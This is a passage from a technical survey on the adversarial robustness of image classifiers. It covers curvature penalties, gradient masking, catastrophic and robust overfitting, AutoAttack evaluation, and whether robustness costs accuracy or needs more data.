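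Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that a few extra rounds of training on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature of the loss around test images. That alone could not tell them whether flatness caused the robustness or merely came with it. So they trained networks for flatness without any adversarial examples, by minimising

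ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here z is a unit vector in the direction of the gradient's sign, where curvature tends to be high, and h is a small distance. The penalty, called CURE, is zero if the gradient doesn't change over that distance. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned with it classified 36.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under 20-step PGD, compared with 0% for ordinary training and 43.7% for adversarial training. Low curvature therefore seems to account for much of the benefit of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from effects beyond second order or from poorly tuned settings.

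Qin and colleagues penalise both parts of their bound across the whole ball:

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction is most wrong. Finding δ* takes a search, but a short one is enough. Their ImageNet network needed two inner steps where the adversarially trained one used 30, and it finished training in 7 hours instead of 36.

These findings seem to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks that are too linear. The conflict mostly disappears when we distinguish the loss from the scores. Scores can be both linear and steep, which is the dangerous case Goodfellow and colleagues described. A loss that is small at the centre and nearly linear across the ball cannot be steep, because it would fall below zero on one side, and a cross-entropy loss is never negative. In symbols, 0 ≤ ℓ(x − δ) ≤ ℓ(x)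 − δ·∇ℓ(x) + γ, so δ·∇ℓ(x) ≤ ℓ(x) + γ. Lowering the ordinary loss and γ together therefore limits the slope. Qin and colleagues derive a related bound from a quadratic approximation. In their experiments, penalising γ alone produced robust networks, although the slope term helped on ImageNet.

### When the gradient leads nowhere

All these methods except the plain Jacobian penalty use gradients of the loss or of the network's predictions to find or describe the dangerous directions. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, the losses it reached were clustered, which suggests that PGD searches their networks well. But this doesn't apply to a network whose gradients are useless. Such a network may have adversarial examples all around its training data and still pass a PGD test, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

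Large scores alone can make PGD fail. Multiplying both weights of the two-input classifier by 100 leaves the decision boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.8/3, or about 0.27, from the input, but raises the score to 80. The probability of the correct class then differs from 1 by less than 10^−34, so a computer using ordinary precision rounds it to 1 and calculates a gradient of exactly zero. As a result, PGD stays at its starting point, even if ε is large enough for a successful attack.

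In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Some defences contained operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness that made each gradient unreliable, and some ran such long computations that gradients vanished or exploded. Their attacks worked around these obstacles and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. They judged that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not mask gradients.

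Their paper also lists checks for whether a search for adversarial examples is working. A many-step search should beat a single step, and an attacker who can see the gradients should beat one who can't. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. A larger ball should make attacks more successful, and with no limit on the perturbation every attack should succeed. If any of these expectations fails, the search is probably broken, and its failure to find adversarial examples is weak evidence that the network is robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran one such check on a larger network trained with their curvature penalty. The network classified 44.5% of images correctly under an attack that used no gradients and 41.1% under PGD, so the gradient attack was stronger, as expected.

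The numerical version of the problem still occurs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found classifiers for marks on voting ballots that were so confident that their gradients came out as zero in floating-point arithmetic. Modifying the attack's loss function fixed this.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training itself can also produce masked gradients, and the risk is greatest when the inner search is weak. A weak search is tempting because it needs little computation. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single signed step of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes only two gradient computations per update. Mądry and colleagues observed that replacing the inner loss with its linear approximation turns their objective into FGSM training. They also found that, for large ε, networks trained with FGSM had no robustness to PGD.

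Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, worked out when this happens. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with one step per update and then attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts, using ε = 8/255 throughout:

| Start of the single step | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
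| Random point in the ball | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point in the ball | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point in the ball | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

A network could be robust for many passes through the data and then suddenly lose all its robustness to PGD within a few passes, even on its training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) adds that accuracy under the single-step attack climbs rapidly during those same passes, so anyone who monitors only the training attack would think the network was improving.

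Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the narrow range of perturbations used in training. A step of size ε from the image changes every coordinate by exactly ε or not at all, and a step of 16/255 from a random point also ends on the edge of the ball, so the network never trains on the points in between. It can lower its loss by correctly classifying the corner where the single step lands, but it can still misclassify other points in the ball.

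Qin and colleagues measured the resulting distortion. When they trained with one or two inner steps, γ was around 10, and the network classified 0% of images correctly under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy under attack rose to about 46%. In plots, the loss surface around a test image was jagged after training with one or two steps and much smoother after training with four or more.

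When the loss is smooth, a weak search for adversarial examples works nearly as well as a strong one. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on adversarial examples, it classified 61.0% of images correctly against a single-step search with ε = 4/255 and 56.9% against a 20-step search. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 38.0% and 0.2%. But a network that withstands a weak search doesn't necessarily have a smooth loss.

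Single-step adversarial training can work despite taking less time than PGD training. With the same time-saving techniques, Wong and colleagues needed 12 minutes for single-step training and 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training. For digit classifiers small enough to verify exactly, they proved that single-step training produced correct classifications throughout a ball of radius 0.1 around 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for PGD training. Masking can't explain that result, because the verification doesn't depend on a search along gradients.

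Their remedies were the random start and early stopping, which ends training when accuracy under PGD on a small batch collapses. Later remedies constrain the shape of the loss. GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), rewards a network when its gradients point the same way at different places in the ball, and it prevented the collapse even with larger balls. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the gap between the loss and its linear approximation, much as Qin and colleagues do.

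The problem remains open, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of training methods that use little compute, calls it a central obstacle. SORA groups the remedies by strategy, including adding randomness to the starting point and adapting step sizes during training. One method from 2025 sets the step size for each image based on how closely its random starting noise matches the direction of the gradient.

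Several recent papers look inside the network for a cause of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features it once shared between classes. The paper compares networks before and after the collapse, so this loss may be a symptom rather than the cause.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this account, FGSM perturbations are so restricted in direction that the network learns to respond to them as a trigger. The paper's remedy kept training stable throughout, while two simpler remedies were less reliable. Networks trained with a standard penalty on large weights lost robustness late in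 training, and those trained with unusually large weights clipped could collapse again at any point. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) also places the cause in the weights. These accounts are compatible with each other and with the older one about restricted perturbations, but researchers have not agreed on a single explanation.

### Testing with several different searches

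If researchers test a defence with only one kind of search, they can't easily tell whether the network is consistent or merely defeats that search. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in standard PGD. Its step size is fixed, so a poor choice can stall the search, and the gradients of its cross-entropy loss vanish when the network is very confident. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that don't need tuning for each new defence.

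Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and halve them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, then resume from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on

−(margin) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by 100, so its value doesn't change and inflating the scores no longer works. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the network's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

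Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. They measured lower accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence still classified 89.48% of images correctly after the cross-entropy search, but 0% after the search with the rescaled loss. Against another defence, FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is among the symptoms that Athalye and colleagues describe.

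The methods in this section did much better. The networks of Mądry and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Wong and colleagues each lost about three points, as did the better of two networks trained with the curvature penalty. The local-linearity network of Qin and colleagues was the only one whose published figure did not fall, and they had already tested it with a search that took much more computation. These results are good evidence that the networks' consistency was mostly real, including that of the single-step networks with random starts.

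Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that results from PGD alone are particularly sensitive to how the tester configures the attack.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES, an established training method, sometimes masks gradients, which can make its results misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that whether this happens depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the weight on the agreement term. The agreement term measures whether the network's outputs match at the points the training search reaches, so a network can do well on it either by becoming flat or by making the search fail.

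## Does consistency near the data cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually get more unaltered images wrong than ordinary networks do. On CIFAR-10, the networks that Wong and colleagues trained with a single-step attack classified about 85% of unaltered images correctly, while an ordinary network reaches about 95%. Some researchers think this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because part of the information that identifies an image is easy for an attacker to reverse. Others think that a classifier can be both accurate and consistent, but that current training methods don't find one.

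### Many weak clues and one strong one

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a data distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

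With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03y, so the average has the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the opposite direction. A classifier that uses only this average has a clean accuracy of 99.87%.

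An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. That classifier's accuracy then drops to 0.13%. The attack cannot flip the strong feature, whose values are 1 and −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no way of combining the features avoids this problem. If ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

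An example with 10,000 inputs shows why. The strong feature agrees with the label in about 9,500 and disagrees in about 500. After the attack, the 9,500 follow the same distribution as the 500, but with the opposite label. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes about 100 errors, so it labels at least 400 of the 500 correctly. It must then mislabel at least 80% of the attacked 9,500, which leaves at most 1,900 correct answers. If it made some of its 100 errors on the other 9,500 inputs instead, it would label fewer attacked inputs correctly.

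The limit comes from the distribution itself, so more data would not help. For a standard linear classifier on slightly stronger weak features, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training works as intended here, raising robust accuracy to 95%, but it also lowers clean accuracy by almost five points, to 95%.

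*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in this example does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the numerical case above, a typical attacked input is more than three million times as likely to have come from the other class, so a classifier is arguably right to change its answer.

### Training on brittle features alone

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for similar clues in real images. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates under the worst allowed perturbation. A brittle feature is useful but not robust.

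To isolate brittle features, they picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it that class as its new label. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

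In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to get the test images wrong, yet accuracy was 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the stricter one, compared with 96.6% after training on the original data. Tiny perturbations therefore contain patterns that also help identify normal photographs.

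Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They replaced each training image with one that produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They started the search for each replacement from an unrelated image, so features that the robust network did not use no longer matched the label. A network trained in the ordinary way on the replacements was accurate on the original test images and resisted many attacks on them.

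Adversarial training discourages a network from using any feature that an attacker can reverse within the ball. These experiments show that it discards information that ordinary networks use. Accuracy must suffer only if the remaining features are not enough to identify every image. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution with brittle features on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although ordinary training doesn't find it. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) offers a theoretical reason, which is that training fits simple features first and can ignore more complex robust ones. A network's reliance on brittle features is therefore weak evidence that no better features were available.

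### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the cost is avoidable. If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, the balls around them do not overlap, so no point needs two different labels. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances in four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

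| Dataset | From a test image to a training image of another class | Between training images of different classes | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

All these distances are at least three times ε. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such images.

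Yang and colleagues then prove that separation makes an accurate and consistent classifier possible. Suppose that every two classes are at least 2r apart. Give each class the score

−(distance from x to the nearest possible image of that class) / r,

and choose the class with the highest score. The proof has three steps:

1. Moving the input by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t. Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
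2. An image has a score of 0 for its own class and at most −2 for every other class. Its margin is therefore at least 2.
3. The guaranteed radius m/(2L) is then at least 2/(2/r) = r.

The classifier correctly labels every image and every point less than r away from an image. If the separation measured in CIFAR-10 holds for all images of its classes, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual ε.

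### Steepness, accuracy and robustness in trained networks

To find out why real networks fall short of this, Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods. They estimated each network's local Lipschitz constant with a gradient search around every test image and averaged the results. They measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD, so stronger attacks would probably lower the figures somewhat. In the table, β is the weight on the agreement term in TRADES.

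| Training method | Estimated local Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Local-linearity penalty | 94.7 | 91.44% | 22.05% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

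Flatter networks were generally more robust, but steepness explains only part of the difference in robustness. The gradient penalty and adversarial training produced almost equally steep networks, yet adversarial training gave twice the robust accuracy. Raising β from 3 to 6 made the network much flatter but increased robust accuracy by only two points and reduced clean accuracy by one. In a summary for UCSD ML, a blog by machine-learning researchers at the University of California, San Diego, the team attributes such losses to underfitting, since a network that has to be too flat cannot fit the data well.

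The effect on clean accuracy also varied by dataset. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 93.47% to 90.33% and raised robust accuracy from 7.89% to 82.25%. On MNIST, the larger of two networks had slightly higher clean accuracy with TRADES at β = 6 than with ordinary training (99.59% compared with 99.51%), and its robust accuracy rose from 86.01% to 98.73%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to the training methods, partly because the robust networks did much better on training images than on test images. They therefore added dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by switching off random units during training. On SVHN with TRADES at β = 3, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, and it halved the estimated Lipschitz constant. Since both accuracies rose, the network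 without dropout had not reached a fundamental limit. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training by 1.7 points but slightly lowered its robust accuracy.

### A limit for images that vary continuously

The proof by Yang and colleagues needs a gap between classes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, studied what happens when images vary continuously instead. In their model, a generator turns a list z of d independent, normally distributed numbers into an image. The generator is smooth, so that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, where L is now the generator's Lipschitz constant. For any classifier that gives no label to more than half of all images, the share of images within distance s of a differently labelled image is at least

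1 − √(π/2) · e^(−s²/(2L²)).

At s = 2L, that share is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on the typical length of the images. If they are scaled so that this length is about √d, and L is 1, then 2L is about a fifth of the typical length when d is 100 and a fiftieth when d is 10,000.

The result follows from a property of the normal distribution in many dimensions. If a region contains half the probability, nearly all of the other half lies within a few units of it. Most images are therefore close to a classifier's boundary, wherever that boundary is, unless the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label.

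This does not contradict the separation proof, which assumes a gap between classes, because a continuous generator leaves no gap. Fawzi and colleagues also allow discontinuous generators, such as one with a separate function for each class, but their bound is weaker for these.

They estimated the bound for CIFAR-10 using a trained generator. Whatever the classifier, at least a quarter of images should have a damaging perturbation no longer than 10% of the typical image's length. In real networks, a quarter of images had a damaging perturbation no longer than 0.02% of that length after ordinary training and 0.2% after adversarial training. Adversarial training increased the distance tenfold, but it was still only a fiftieth of the limit. The usual ball is also smaller than the limit, since changing every colour value by 8/255 amounts to about 6% of the length of an image whose root-mean-square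 value is 0.5. The estimate depends on an imperfect generator, but it doesn't rule out a classifier that is consistent within this ball around at least three quarters of CIFAR-10 images.

### Smoothness needs more parameters

An accurate, flat function may exist and still be too complicated for a given network to represent. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied this problem for data with noisy labels. The noise level is the error that even the best predictor makes because the labels are partly random, and a network that gets below it on its training data has memorised some of the randomness. If a network with p parameters does this on n examples with d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

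√(nd/p).

A network needs about n parameters to fit the labels, but about nd to fit them with a Lipschitz constant near 1.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore constant factors, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, 3.9 for one with 10 million, and 1 for one with 154 million.

In the simplest case, each label is randomly 1 or −1. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, so any function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant across most of the data. Such a function can rarely fit examples with both labels, and the chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

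Bubeck and Sellke also applied the formula to real datasets, though they call this highly speculative. They replaced d with a smaller effective dimension because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST, they predicted that a robust network needs 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10^5 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10^6. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time had.

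The law concerns training error and the network's steepest slope anywhere, so it doesn't directly limit accuracy on new images. A network can also avoid it by stopping training before it memorises the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without isoperimetry, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends it to classifiers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant because their labels jump at the boundary. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) works out explicit constants for the original law, including a factor of 1/512, so the proven bound is very loose for networks of practical size. The law is more informative about how the required network size grows with the data.

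Making a network larger also doesn't guarantee consistency. Wu and colleagues found that wider networks trained with TRADES were less stable, and they recommend giving the consistency term more weight as width increases.

Even without label noise, consistency can require a larger network. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) studied how large a network must be to correctly classify every point in a ball around each example when the classes are separated. The answer depends on ρ, the ball's radius divided by half the smallest distance between classes. When ρ is extremely small, consistency requires almost no extra parameters. However, for a dataset with as many examples and input dimensions as CIFAR-10, their proof covers ρ only up to about 7 × 10^−8 in the ℓ2 norm, whereas the usual ℓ∞ ball has a ρ of about 0.29. At that value, some datasets require at least about 260 units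 in the first hidden layer. Modern networks are much larger, but this is only a lower bound.

### Where the two cases conflict

Both sides accept that ordinary networks use brittle features and that adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. They disagree about whether the robust features of natural images contain enough information to replace the brittle ones. Yang and colleagues object that the distribution Tsipras and colleagues use is unrealistic because its classes overlap, while the classes in real datasets are separated.

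We cannot settle this question by measuring distances in a sample. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution with 10,000 weak features. Every pair will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, while 2ε is 0.12. The sample therefore looks well separated, even though no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy above 19%. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the coordinate that differs most, so high-dimensional examples easily look far apart. For any such sample, some function is correct everywhere within ε of every test point, but constructing it would require knowing the test labels.

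Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that a perfect classifier exists for the whole distribution, which would follow only if the separation in their sample were representative of all images. Their dropout results are better evidence that training methods cause part of the loss in accuracy, because they show real networks becoming both more accurate and more robust.

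People seem to be both accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore brittle features. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that relies on brittle features will lose accuracy when training stops it from using them.

### How large is the cost now?

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from the RobustBench ranking with that of ordinary networks. The fairest comparison uses the 90 robust networks for which a published accuracy exists for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training:

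| Dataset and ball | Networks compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

The networks in each row vary in quality and robustness, so these averages do not measure an unavoidable loss of accuracy. The baselines also come from different papers and training recipes. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ ranking trained on extra data, which may make their loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

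The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary network improved only from 87.54% to 91.00%. Better architectures account for some of this gain. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, from 2024, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, both far above those of the adversarially trained networks that Yang and colleagues tested in 2020. This progress supports their view that much of the early loss came from the methods, but it does not show whether the rest will disappear. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

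The same change in training can also lower accuracy under attack in one network and raise it in another. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a mixture of unaltered images and images attacked with several values of ε. Doubling the weight on unaltered CIFAR-10 images raised a large network's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. In a smaller network, both measures improved, with clean accuracy rising from 92.08% to 92.77% and accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%.

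## Does consistency at training points carry over to new points?

Adversarial training requires a network to be consistent only within a small ball around each training image. A ball of radius 8/255 contains only near-copies of the image at its centre, so a new image hardly ever falls inside one. To resist attacks on new images, the network therefore has to be consistent in places where training never required it to be, and language models have the same problem.

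On CIFAR-10, much of the consistency does not carry over. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a large network with PGD until it classified almost all the training images correctly, even under attack. It classified 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 percentage points fewer than on attacked training images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly, so it could recognise most new images but often did not behave consistently around them. On MNIST, the same method gave a robust accuracy of about 90%, with only a small gap between training and test images.

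Wei, Zhou and Wu (2023), in *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, blame the training objective, which treats every image separately and so does not relate the network's behaviour in one ball to its behaviour in the next. They add a penalty to keep the relative distances of each image's nearest training neighbours the same in the network's output as in the input. If training images were extremely densely packed, this penalty would limit the local Lipschitz constant between them. Wei and colleagues concede that real datasets hardly meet that condition, but the penalty did improve robustness in their experiments.

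### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people often train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving even after the network has memorised its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, and cut the learning rate to a tenth after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%. By the end it had dropped to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images had kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting, and they found it on every dataset they tried:

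| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy at its peak | Robust accuracy at the end | Clean accuracy at the peak | Clean accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, ordinary error fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, but boundary error grew from 29.3% to 38.0%. Further training made the network a little better at recognising new images but much less consistent around them. The ImageNet row comes from further training a network that other researchers had released, and its final figures varied widely from epoch to epoch.

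Robust overfitting shows up only on images held out of training, whereas a stronger attack can reveal catastrophic overfitting on the training images themselves. In robust overfitting, as training continues, the network gets better at resisting the training attack on the training images but worse at resisting it on new ones.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them throughout training, and kept the version of the network that did best. For a smaller network, a ResNet-18, the version they kept had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on test images, compared with 53.3% for the best version they could have chosen.

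Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains from new training methods. TRADES, whose developers had stopped training early, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement on PGD training. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% in the same test. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4% under their slightly stronger attack.

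No other method tested worked as well on its own. Smoother learning-rate schedules lowered the peak in robust accuracy without preventing the later decline. Penalties on large weights, masking random patches of each image and blending pairs of images each gave a final robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2% on the ResNet-18. Excess capacity did not cause the decline. Doubling the width of the wide residual network raised its peak from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, though the larger network still lost seven points between the two.

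Choosing a checkpoint by its robustness on held-out images is still standard, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* does so after every epoch. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that bilevel adversarial training, in which the attack and the weight update have different objectives, eliminates the decline on CIFAR-10.

### Some training images lose out

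The training objective is an average over images, so it can improve while some images become easier to attack. If two images each have a worst-case loss of 1.0, and training lowers one loss to 0.2 but raises the other to 1.5, the average falls to 0.85. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, call this a robust shortcut and argue that it contributes to robust overfitting.

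An image's vulnerability here is how much an attack raises its loss, ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x). As a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, vulnerability became steadily more uneven across the training images. The most vulnerable tenth grew more vulnerable on average, while the average for the least vulnerable tenth fell below zero, meaning the attack lowered their average loss.

Li and Spratling also took the most robust version of the network and moved each training image along the direction that PGD had found, until the label changed. The distances varied enormously:

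- About 5% of images changed label within a third of ε.
- About 20% changed label within ε.
- About half kept their label even at 2ε.
- About 14% kept their label however far they moved, which the limits on pixel values capped at a little over 30ε.

Under this threat model, the attacker can't go beyond ε, so consistency at 2ε or 30ε doesn't increase robust accuracy. However, the measurements follow only one direction per image, and the decision boundary may be closer in another direction.

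To test whether unevenness causes overfitting, Li and Spratling fine-tuned an adversarially trained network with an extra penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch:

η‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖².

As the penalty weight η rose from 0 to 4, vulnerability became more even across the training images and fell sharply on the test images. Robust accuracy on test images also rose, but by less, because clean accuracy fell. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty also makes the network flatter in general, which could explain part of the gain.

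Their full method, instance-adaptive smoothing, applies such a penalty to every training image and makes it stronger for more vulnerable images. It trains the network to keep its scores stable under damaging changes to its weights as well as to the input. Several earlier methods did nearly the opposite and gave larger balls to images that were hard to attack. Li and Spratling argue that the network is already more consistent around those images than it needs to be. They report that their method produces more robust networks than standard adversarial training and the related methods they compared.

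### How many examples does robustness need?

Better training can't help much if the training set holds too little information. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this can happen even with very simple data. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has d coordinates. The mean of x is yθ, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers with length √d, and each coordinate also has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. After seeing n labelled examples, a learner can estimate θ by averaging them:

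w = (1/n) · (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ).

It then labels a new input by the sign of w·x.

If d = 10,000, σ = 6, and every entry of θ is 1 or −1, then with a single example the noise in each entry of w is six times as large as the signal. But the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel, so for a new input the score y(w·x) has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 3,650, which gives a clean accuracy of about 99.7%.

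An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 will push against the sign of every weight, which lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 24,300. Robust accuracy is then almost zero. It rises to about 78% with nine examples and about 99% with 16, because more examples reduce the noise in the weights, which caused most of the drop in score. A learner who knew θ exactly would have a mean score of 5,000 under attack, with a standard deviation of 600, and would almost never be wrong. By contrast, in the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, no amount of data produces a classifier that is both very accurate and robust.

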